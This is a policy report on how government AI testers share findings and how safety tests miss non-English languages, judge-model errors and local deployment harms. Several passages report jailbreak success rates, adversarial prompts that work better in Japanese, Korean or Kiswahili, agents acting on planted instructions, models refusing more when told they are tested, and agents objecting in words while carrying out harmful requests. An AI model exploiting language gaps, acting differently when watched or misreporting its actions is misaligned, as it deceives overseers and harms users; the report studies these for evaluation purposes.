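Government testers share most of what they learn with only a few organisations. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI shares its findings day to day with AI companies, national security partners and "international counterparts".

| What a test produces | Who receives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes before release | Every user of the model | GPT-5, 2025 |
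| Public report or summary | Anyone | Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 |
| Testing software and methods | Anyone with staff to use them | Inspect, AISI's open-source testing tool |
| Confidential findings | The developer and selected partners | AISI's regular exchanges with companies and allies |
| Classified results | US agencies | Benchmarking since June 2026 |
| Nothing, because the test did not take place | No one | British pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 |

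A country probably benefits most from the fixes that another government's tests lead to, and it gets them without having to ask for them or even know about them. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and according to CEPA, all of them were fixed before release. On release day, ChatGPT users in Lagos got the same repaired model as users in London.

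A government can act on another government's public report, provided that it reads the original and not just someone else's description of it. AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's decision not to release the model generally. CEPA describes the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI's own summary is more restrained. It reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The finding was still serious, but the attacks were on simulated networks rather than real infrastructure, and an energy ministry would plan differently depending on which description it read.

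Britain shares confidential findings with countries it has chosen to work with. Its April 2024 agreement with the United States covered joint tests and shared access to models. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. Kenya is the only African member of the International Network, to which Britain also belongs. These arrangements may lead to private warnings about particular models, but the public descriptions don't promise any. AISI speaks of sharing findings with "allies", a term that excludes most countries without their own testers.

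More openness from testers would help those countries. Their governments need to know which version the testers had and for how long, which safeguards they attacked and in what languages, whether they found serious flaws, and whether they tested again after the fix. Testers can publish all of that while withholding details that would help attackers and that importing governments don't need, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard or the exact step at which a model fixed a failing virus protocol. The account of GPT-5, for example, gives the number of flaws, the danger they posed and the outcome without describing an attack. It doesn't mention languages, so a reader in Lagos cannot tell whether anyone tried the same attacks in Hausa.

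Selective disclosure carries some risk. Even a vague statement that a type of attack works can encourage people to try it, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. But secrecy hides embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones, and outsiders cannot tell which kind a government has withheld.

AISI's dependence on goodwill could also make it reluctant to publish results that annoy a developer. There was little sign of this in 2026. AISI publicised the Mythos 5 incident, which embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute, and its finding on GPT-6 Astra was unflattering to OpenAI. The known interruption of its access came from the White House, where officials gave a reason other than unwelcome results. But outsiders cannot check which findings AISI left out, and the pressure would grow if a developer threatened to stop cooperating.

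### Who tests Chinese models

China is the other main exporter, and its testing rules serve mainly to control what people in China can read. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies test the model with at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content that Chinese law forbids. The regulator publishes lists of registered services without their test results, and the measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A ministry in Jakarta or Addis Ababa can therefore learn very little from registration about a Chinese model that a local company has downloaded.

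Some Chinese research on severe risks is public. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, reported on tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation. It judged that none of the models had crossed its red lines. CEPA counts China among the countries that have set up a safety institute since 2024. But foreign governments still have no Chinese equivalent of AISI's regular reports on named new models.

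British and American testers partly fill the gap, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can test them. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Later in July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own.

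Countries that will never get a closed model early can still learn from a British report on what a closed American model can do to a computer network. If the gap between closed and downloadable models holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities, and remove its safeguards, in about half a year. A national cybersecurity agency could use that time to patch its systems, even if nobody in the country uses the American model.

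Chinese models have done worse in tests of their safeguards than in tests of their abilities. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (wording requests to get round refusals), compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek has released newer models since, so these figures are out of date, but they still matter to a government whose companies run R1-0528.

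The US centre is not a neutral judge of these models. Its official tasks include looking for security flaws, "malign foreign influence" and hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. NIST lists no similar search for American influence in American models, though a government in India or Brazil might also want one. The bias probably affects what the centre chooses to test more than the measurements, since anyone with enough chips can download the same weights and repeat the test. Britain's participation also offers some reassurance, because AISI found that Chinese models were catching up, which does not help anyone trying to sell American ones.

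### Shared fixes and national interests

The case for letting powerful states test first rests on repairs to the model itself, like those to GPT-5, which reach every country that uses it. The case is weaker for flaws that the model can find in other software. Whoever first gets access to a model that is very good at hacking can use it to find and fix weak points before attackers get similar tools. The White House gave this reason for going ahead of Britain. Some of these fixes help other countries, because much of the world runs American software. But an American review does not fix a tax system written in Lusaka, and the system's operators may first learn of the model on the day it goes on sale.

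Commercial interests also affect the American position. The priorities NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March include shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. CAISSI's current tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its parent, the Commerce Department, is also setting up what the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for exporting American systems. A country that relies on CAISSI's view of an American model is therefore relying on a department that wants it to buy the model and may oppose conditions on its use. This doesn't make the centre's measurements wrong, but it gives the centre a reason to publish less about American weaknesses, which fits its record since 2025.

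Britain has fewer products to protect, and both Washington and Brussels respect AISI's work, according to CEPA. But Britain has its own interests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British testing firms win contracts, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. AISI's main weakness as a source for other countries is that Washington can cut off its access to models. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, called its partnership with the US government "very robust" in the August CEPA article, weeks before the White House asked developers to withhold their models.

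## What tests in English miss

A safeguard that works in English can fail when a user makes the same request in Hausa or Telugu. System cards give few results by language, and government testers often don't state which languages they used. The fullest public evidence comes from two exercises in which several countries' institutes tested the same models together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which found that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. The models it covered are old. Studies from 2026 suggest that the gap is now small in the best closed models, at least in widely spoken languages, but still large in many smaller and open-weight models.

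### Why a safeguard can fail in another language

Models learn to refuse largely from English examples. Their training data also includes far less text of any kind in lower-resourced languages, which have little digital text to train or test on. Telugu is one of these, despite being the 18th most spoken language. A model may therefore detect a dangerous request in English but miss it in Telugu.

A model may represent harm differently in different languages. Researchers can identify "features", patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular ideas. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that in one of Meta's open-weight Llama models, the five features most strongly linked to harm in English do not overlap with the five in Hindi. If so, training the model to refuse when the English features are active might do little to make it refuse harmful requests in Hindi. But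 this is evidence from one model and one pair of languages.

Poor language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that misunderstands a request for help with fraud may give an irrelevant answer, which is harmless only by accident. The Canadian specialist who graded Telugu answers in the joint exercise found many like this. Some researchers count them as successes. *When Safety Speaks a Language*, for example, tells its judge models to treat incoherent answers as safe. As a model's Telugu improves, it will lose this accidental protection, so its refusals will have to improve too.

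Literal translation can spoil a test. One English prompt in the exercise asked the model to forge handwriting. The Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy", so the request sounded much more innocent. A difference between the two answers would therefore be weak evidence about the safeguard. Canada's team translated its prompts into formal Farsi, although many people would write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

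Multilingual people also mix languages within a message. Telugu speakers online often insert English or Hindi words, sometimes in a different script, and a test in pure Telugu doesn't cover those messages. Models sometimes reply in a different language from the prompt, which makes even a sound refusal of little use to someone who cannot read it. One model in the exercise answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and both models often answered Cantonese prompts in Mandarin.

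Filters outside the model can have the same weaknesses. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which covers eight languages used in Southeast Asia, attributes weak filtering in the region to poor machine translation and missing local topics.

### The ten-language exercise

By February 2025, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain had tested two open-weight models through the International Network, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. They published a short account that month and the full paper in January 2026.

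The English test had 699 prompts on five types of harm. Of these, 148 were on privacy, 100 each were on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and 251 were adversarial prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The participants produced over 6,000 new translations in nine other languages, some by hand and some by machine, and native speakers checked the results. Some versions covered only part of the test. The Cantonese version had 148 prompts and the Farsi version 248, and neither included the adversarial ones.

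| Participant | Languages graded | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Malay | Led the exercise, ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the grading guide |
| Japan | Japanese | Helped lead, supplied translations, reran the Japanese tests |
| Canada | Cantonese, Farsi, Telugu | Corrected machine translations in these languages |
| Australia | Mandarin Chinese | Reran the Mandarin tests |
| France | French | Supplied a benchmark for separate hacking tests |
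| Kenya | Kiswahili | |
| South Korea | Korean | Translated material for the hacking tests |
| Britain | | Helped lead, ran the hacking tests |

Singapore ran the prompts on both models and had a third model judge the answers. Speakers of each language then graded the answers, and their grades overrode the judge model's where the two disagreed. Participants could contribute without a large institute. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits five research organisations, including a university institute and a unit of the national science agency, with providing the country's technical expertise.

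The main measure was the acceptability rate, the percentage of answers that are safe and relevant and don't enable harm. An answer can be acceptable without being a refusal, for instance if it suggests a legal alternative. The mean rate was 85.1% for the model the paper calls Model A and 73.7% for Model B. In every language, results were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Languages with weaker results included Japanese and Mandarin as well as lower-resourced ones like Kiswahili.

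The gaps on adversarial prompts are much larger than the average gaps. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan's team reported that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. South Korea's team looked at 127 cases in which the models' answers differed between Korean and English. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them, and only in English in 29.

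On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, with an acceptability rate about 8 points lower for Model A and about 14 points lower for Model B. A common fault in the English answers was to begin with a warning and then provide the private information anyway. The overall gap between French and English was only about one point because two larger differences cancelled out. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on adversarial prompts.

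Only a fluent reader would notice some of the failures. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer was to avoid contact and call the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar but included advice to talk to the neighbour directly. The Canadian grader found the English answer acceptable and the Farsi one unacceptable in 21 of 496 cases.

The results are less useful to a government choosing a model than they look. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model is A and which is B, so a Kenyan ministry whose supplier uses Gemma 2 cannot look up how that model did in Kiswahili. The purpose of the exercise was to learn how to test, and *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' short account from February, warns readers not to treat the results as evidence that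 either model is safe to release.

The human grades also have weaknesses. Most languages had few graders, and Telugu and Farsi had only one each. South Korea used four, who often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. According to the Japanese team, graders could see the judge model's verdict before giving their own, which may have made the two agree more often.

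### How much to trust a score

Human grading is slow, so most large tests depend on judge models. The joint exercise checked its judge by measuring the discrepancy rate, the percentage of answers on which the judge and the human graders disagreed. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages and was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

The judge erred most often on answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, because it often missed the harmful help after the warning. In Farsi, it overlooked refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, although Farsi speakers tend to explain before they decline because a blunt refusal can seem rude. It also gave different verdicts on the same story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition, depending on whether he had a Western or an Afghan name.

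A discrepancy rate allows a reader to work out how far wrong a published score could be. Suppose a judge model accepts 90% of answers in some language and disagrees with human graders on 15%. The disagreements can go in two directions:

- If the judge was too lenient every time, humans would reject 15 points' worth of the answers it accepted. The human rate would be 90 − 15 = 75%.
- The judge cannot have been too strict on all 15%, because it rejected only 10% of answers. At most, humans would accept all of those 10%, and the other 5% would be answers that the judge wrongly accepted. The human rate would be 90 + 10 − 5 = 95%.

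The human rate is therefore between 75% and 95%. An official who saw only the judge's 90% would not know whether 5% or 25% of the answers were unacceptable.

The judge's errors tend to be too lenient. On 400 Japanese prompts, it accepted 359 of one model's answers (about 90%), while human graders accepted 319 (about 80%). In all 40 disagreements on acceptability, the judge wrongly accepted the answer. For the other model, the judge accepted 389 answers and the humans 370, and every error was again in the same direction. Humans agreed with all of the judge's rejections, so a government could use such a judge to find bad answers but should not rely on it to certify good ones.

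The number of prompts also limits a score's precision. If a model gives acceptable answers to 80 of 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 8 points either way. With 400 prompts, it would be about 4 points.

Scores in both languages are uncertain, so with 100 separate prompts in each, a difference of less than about 11 points could be due to chance. The margin is smaller when the prompts are translations of each other, because some of the random variation cancels out. Even so, many of the detailed results in the joint exercise are uncertain, since three of its five harm types had only 100 prompts. Japan's team found one model slightly safer in Japanese (91.7%) than in English (89.6%) on one set of questions, but the set had about 48 questions, so the difference is a single answer.

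*Inspect India Evals* (2026), an open set of tests for India, has a similar limit. Its module on refusals contains 50 harmful prompts, each in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. That is enough to catch a model that refuses in English but often fails to refuse in Tamil, though not enough to measure a small difference, because at a refusal rate of 80% the margin of error would be about 11 points.

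Other research finds judge models unreliable across languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a 2025 test of five judges in 25 languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower in lower-resourced languages, even for judges with multilingual training.

Judge models can do better when used with more care. The study behind the Hindi finding took the majority verdict of three judge models. In a check of 200 verdicts per language, these matched human grades about 94% of the time on average. But *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that used judge models and finds several that did not compare them with humans in each language. One reported only a combined figure for its two languages.

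A judge that works well in English may also be the wrong choice elsewhere. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 judge configurations for a test in English and Korean by Scale AI, an American company, and South Korea's AI safety institute. It ranked panels of three judges by F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.882 there, but only 0.754 on prompts rewritten for Korean language and settings. Some judges also decline to grade harmful material. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge, but it graded only 77.4% of the cases because it refused the others. If researchers leave out the refused cases, the score covers only the answers the judge was willing to grade.

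### When the model acts as an agent

Members of the network then ran a similar exercise on AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that Britain led one part, on hacking, and Singapore led the other, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The fraud and leak tests covered English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

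The participants had to translate the agents' tools as well as the tasks. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment service. If a translator changed a customer's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Singapore again ran the main tests, and the other participants graded their own languages. France and South Korea also ran variations. This time the graders' main worksheet did not include the judges' verdicts.

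The main measure was the pass rate, the percentage of tasks that human graders marked as a pass. To pass, the agent had to refuse malicious tasks, ignore malicious instructions that someone else had planted in the material it was using, and either handle ambiguous tasks without causing harm or ask for clarification.

Depending on the language, pass rates were about 33 to 57% for the larger, closed model and about 14 to 35% for the smaller, open-weight one. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, because of a technical failure. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The smaller model's average pass rate of 23% therefore does not show that it caused harm in the other 77% of cases.

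The languages did not rank in a consistent order. English was slightly ahead overall, at around 40%, but only for the larger model. The order also changed with the type of risk and task. With 156 tasks, each score has a margin of error of up to 8 points, so some changes in order are probably noise.

Judge models, which grade other models' behavior, agreed with humans less often on agent tasks than on conversations. One judge disagreed with humans on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The judges were more lenient than humans in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a government cannot correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

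### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Mistral Large and Gemma 2 came out in 2024, and later results are mixed. The best closed models now refuse requests in widely spoken languages such as Hindi and Spanish about as often as in English. Smaller models and open-weight models often still show a large gap, with more refusals in English in some cases and fewer in others.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 test, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of harmful prompts in English and 28.25% in Bengali.

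In an October 2026 study, Bonás and colleagues tested 30 models as office agents in Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi, Mandarin and English. They gave each model 21 ordinary tools and made unethical requests, such as asking it to hide female applicants from a recruiter. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful action in any of the five languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a companion test, which suggests that its result was not due to an inability to use the tools.

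Cheaper models were often much worse. When its standing instructions told it to refuse unethical requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, still acted on 1.23% of the harmful requests in English and 40.22% in Hindi. With those instructions, models took harmful actions more often in Hindi and Portuguese than in English. Without them, rates were higher in Hindi and Spanish than in English, though the Hindi result was less certain. For most models, the instructions mattered more than the language. Across all 30 models, harmful actions rose from 2.76% of cases with the instructions to 13.64% without them.

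The study also found a problem that a test of written answers would miss. In 8.57% of cases where a model made substantive use of a tool, it refused or objected in words while carrying out the harmful request. By the judge's count, the share was about 3% in Spanish and 16% in Mandarin, but a person checked the judge's labels only in Portuguese. Other reasons for caution are that Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the scenarios from Portuguese without systematic human review, and that some of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, which makes two of the models tested.

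Sometimes the protection comes from the developer's service rather than the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters in their APIs blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters protect API users in São Paulo, but the scores don't measure how the models themselves behave in Portuguese.

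Most of the other models in that test were only slightly less safe across all four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to an average of 0.53 across the four languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since that average includes English, its score for the other three languages alone would be about 0.49. DeepSeek's two models and GPT-4o did slightly better outside English.

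Lee and colleagues gave 14 models adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime in English and Korean. On the prompts that had no local setting, 12 of the models gave less help with harmful requests in Korean. The researchers suspect this difference is partly an artefact, because they had refined many of the prompts against American models in English, and the prompts may have become less effective in translation. When they switched to short, direct requests, the five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five general-purpose open-weight models complied more often, by 6.0 points.

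The closed models were also more cautious with harmless requests in Korean, refusing 11.3% of them compared with 7.0% in English. A test that counts only harmful answers would score the models better in Korean, even though more people with legitimate questions get no answer.

Results in Indian languages also depend on the model and on whether it is told that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared how often four open-weight models refused harmful prompts when the context suggested real use and when it stated that they were being tested.

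| Model | English, real use | Telugu, real use | English, told it is a test | Telugu, told it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 91.5% | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 66.8% | 91.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 64.3% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma refused far more often in Telugu than in English, while the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused less often in Telugu. Sarvam-M, from an Indian company, had the smallest gap between the languages. When it was clear that the prompts were a test, all four models refused more often and the gap between the languages shrank. Qwen2.5-72B's gap of 11.6 points almost disappeared. A government whose test is easy to recognise could therefore miss a difference in safety between the languages that users would encounter.

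Two other studies of South Asian and African languages mostly cover older models. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages with prompts based on local culture and classed 18.7% of the answers as unsafe. The rate was 20.7% for GPT-4o and 49.5% for the Qwen model. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. All six are well behind the current frontier.

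*LSR*, published in March 2026, reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages, Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The first three have tens of millions of native speakers each. The test came out months before Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the result may not hold for those models. Anyone with access to the models and help from speakers of these languages could repeat the test, because it runs on Inspect, AISI's open-source tool.

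Even if a model's refusals improve, it may still understand some languages less well than others. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a series of languages and back, and a judge model scored the results. Gemini 3 Flash performed best, averaging 93.0 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the low-resource languages. A clinic chatbot could therefore refuse dangerous requests as reliably in Chichewa as in English but misunderstand more patients who use Chichewa.

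## Harms that depend on local institutions

Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in another country, because the institutions around it are different there. Orembo works at the research organisation Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. The article distinguishes model risks, which come from what a model can do, such as plan a cyberattack, from deployment risks, which arise from how and where people use a system. A Kenyan market trader faces a deployment risk if her bank uses an AI system to score borrowers and rejects her without giving a reason. Better refusals of harmful requests in Kiswahili would not help her.

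### From disclosure to consequences

Many AI rules work by producing information. A transparency report describes how a system performs, and a risk tier assigns stricter duties to more dangerous uses. Suppose the trader's bank reports that its system rejects informal workers twice as often as salaried workers with the same repayment record. The report helps those workers only if a journalist notices it, a regulator orders a change, or a rejected applicant sues and wins. Orembo argues that people who design such rules take working courts, regulators and a free press for granted. Where these are missing, the bank can comply fully and keep rejecting informal workers at the same rate.

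National wealth is a poor guide to whether a particular rule will work, as two cases in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) illustrate. In Argentina, the city of Buenos Aires used facial recognition to look for fugitives, and two civil society organisations challenged it in court. Court-ordered examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and in 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional. New York City, which is much richer, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered by the law published one.

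Orembo's category also mixes problems that need different remedies. It includes both a medical translation tool that fails in an untested language and a welfare system with no right of appeal. A laboratory could find the translation fault if somebody there spoke the language. No test of a model would reveal that claimants cannot appeal, and only the government can give them that right.

### Antibiotics and insecticide

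Orembo's example of a dangerous translation comes from the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. The United Nations released the report on July 1 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027.

The panel finds the Global South disproportionately exposed to AI risks. Its reasons include reliance on foreign software, limited capacity to withstand or repair damage, and gaps in local data that make systems perform worse. Safeguards may also miss local forms of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Orembo credits the panel with a warning that AI is least predictable in low-resource settings. The panel itself considers AI systems unready for high-stakes use unless people have adapted, constrained and tested them for the local language and culture.

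The panel also describes successes that depended on institutions. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. An existing care network made sure patients who needed treatment got it. The same software would have saved far less sight in a district with no eye clinic. The panel therefore wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, its users and the place where they work.

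The translation error was in Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the panel, machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". The original study, *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), tested Google Translate in Tigrinya and Amharic. It used 500 English sentences for each language, half from public health information and half from discharge summaries written at a Boston hospital. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much clinical harm it could do, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their labels.

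Tigrinya translations repeatedly rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticide". In Amharic, one translation omitted the name of the drug a patient was supposed to take, and another turned advice to "wean down" a medication into an aim to cut off breasts. Across both languages, 46.6% of the sentences meant for patients failed to keep the original meaning, compared with 38.5% of the general health sentences. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose sentences to bring out a wide variety of errors.

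They also tried to fix the errors, either by having an AI model simplify the English first or by translating through Arabic, which is related to both languages and better supported. Each remedy removed some errors and introduced others, but neither stopped "antibiotics" from being translated as "insecticide".

The panel later put the example in a passage about generative AI, and Orembo used it in an argument about frontier safety tests, but neither mentioned Google Translate. The study shows that a widely used tool consistently made a dangerous error in 2025. It doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude makes the same error, though a Tigrinya speaker could check this in a few minutes. The sentences were test material, and Nigatu and colleagues do not report that any patient received them.

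The danger depends on who reads the translation. A Tigrinya-speaking nurse in northern Ethiopia would probably notice the insecticide error at once, but a doctor in Boston who gave the same page to an Eritrean patient would not, unless the hospital had an interpreter. In Eritrea, the greater risk may be a machine-translated health website that people read on their own.

### A bias test made for another society

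Even a perfectly translated test can miss the social biases of the country where a model is used. Many developers test for social bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which was built around American social groups. Its questions come in pairs. In an Indian version, the first might read: "A Brahmin student and a Dalit student sat an exam, and one of them cheated. Who cheated?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks the Dalit student, whose caste has long faced discrimination, is relying on a stereotype. The second question adds a sentence that identifies who cheated, to check that the model can answer correctly when given the facts.

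The original BBQ has no questions about caste. A Hindi translation would therefore only test for stereotypes about American groups, and a model could get a perfect score and still stereotype Dalits as cheats. The bias test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has the same limit, since it was in English and concerned the United States.

Fixing this took the template review, human checking, seven translations and new scoring measures that Dias describes. The result, *BharatBBQ* (2025), covers 13 dimensions of identity, including caste, religion, region and combinations such as religion with gender. It has more than 392,000 examples, about 49,000 in each of eight languages, including English. Caste questions need particular care because, according to *Inspect India Evals*, they have to distinguish Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra and Dalit contexts, each with its own stereotypes.

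The researchers ran the test on five families of open models and found significantly more bias in the Indian languages than in English. So even an English test with caste questions would have understated those models' bias for most Indian users. Newer frontier models may do better, but an American bias score cannot show whether they do.

In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues present another Indian test, which was not adapted from BBQ. They asked experts to help list more than 1,800 topics on which stereotypes were likely to appear. The test covers 85 groups defined by caste, religion, region or tribe, and uses 20,000 scenario templates that people checked by hand. Other countries could reuse either method, but Kenya, for example, would have to write its own questions about its ethnic groups.

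### Fewer than twenty audits in a decade

A bias test shows how a model tends to answer, but learning how a system affects the people who depend on it requires auditing it in use, with its real data and the staff who act on its results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, an auditing organisation whose non-profit arm published their paper. In July 2026 they counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or 10 to 15 by the strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

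The number of audits depends heavily on what counts as one. Eticas itself made 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and a Chilean university laboratory made more than a dozen. Including all of these would take the total past 20. The total may also leave out confidential audits. Eticas sells audits, which gives it an interest in showing that there are too few. But even 50 would be few for regions where most of the world's people live, and the paper found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

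In one of the published audits, commissioned by the Inter-American Development Bank, Eticas examined Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 centres. The auditors interviewed developers and clinicians, reviewed how the system handled personal data, and compared its predictions with patient outcomes in 2,874 records from one hospital.

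Robot Laura is designed to raise more alarms than necessary so that it misses few patients. It predicted death in hospital for 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, though only 17.4% and 12.3% died. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the prediction was right for 67.9% of the men it flagged but only 39.3% of the women. The system was also more likely to miss women in danger than men of that age. Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff about these differences and that the developer recalibrate the system.

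The figures come from a single hospital. Each hospital's medical team negotiates its own alarm thresholds, so the same software might produce different results at another hospital in Brazil.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also describe an unreleased audit of a system that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk in an unnamed Latin American country. The developers wanted to find children whose rights were in danger, but they trained the model to predict which children would enter a protection programme that separates them from their families. They chose this target because the model could predict it best. The system could therefore easily miss children whom the authorities had never noticed.

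The system's headline score was 0.94. This means that if one picks at random a child who entered the programme and a child who did not, the model ranks the first as riskier 94% of the time. Caseworkers could easily mistake that for 94% accuracy. In practice the system raised alerts for the top 5% of scores, and at that level it caught 73% of the children who were later separated. Only about 3 in 1,000 children were, so for every 100,000 children the results would look roughly like this:

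- The system flags 5,000 children.
- About 300 children enter the programme. The system flagged 219 of them and missed 81.
- About 4% of the flagged children enter the programme (219 ÷ 5,000).

The system could still be useful for offering help to families, but a caseworker who ignored every unflagged child would miss more than a quarter of the cases. The model gave indigenous children higher scores, even though its developers had left indigenous status out of the data. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the training data included none.

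Eticas delivered the report in March 2020 with a list of remedies. The institutions that commissioned it never published it, and Eticas doesn't know whether they adopted any of the remedies. The evidence existed, but no journalist, court or affected family could use it, which is the situation Orembo describes.

Neither of these systems is a frontier model, and most of the others audited were also built for a single task. The audits show that a system can fail because of its target, its records or the people who act on its output, and a company that builds on a frontier model can make the same mistakes. But the audits can't show how often frontier models cause such harm. They also don't show that poor countries suffer more of it, because the paper doesn't compare them with similar audits in rich countries.

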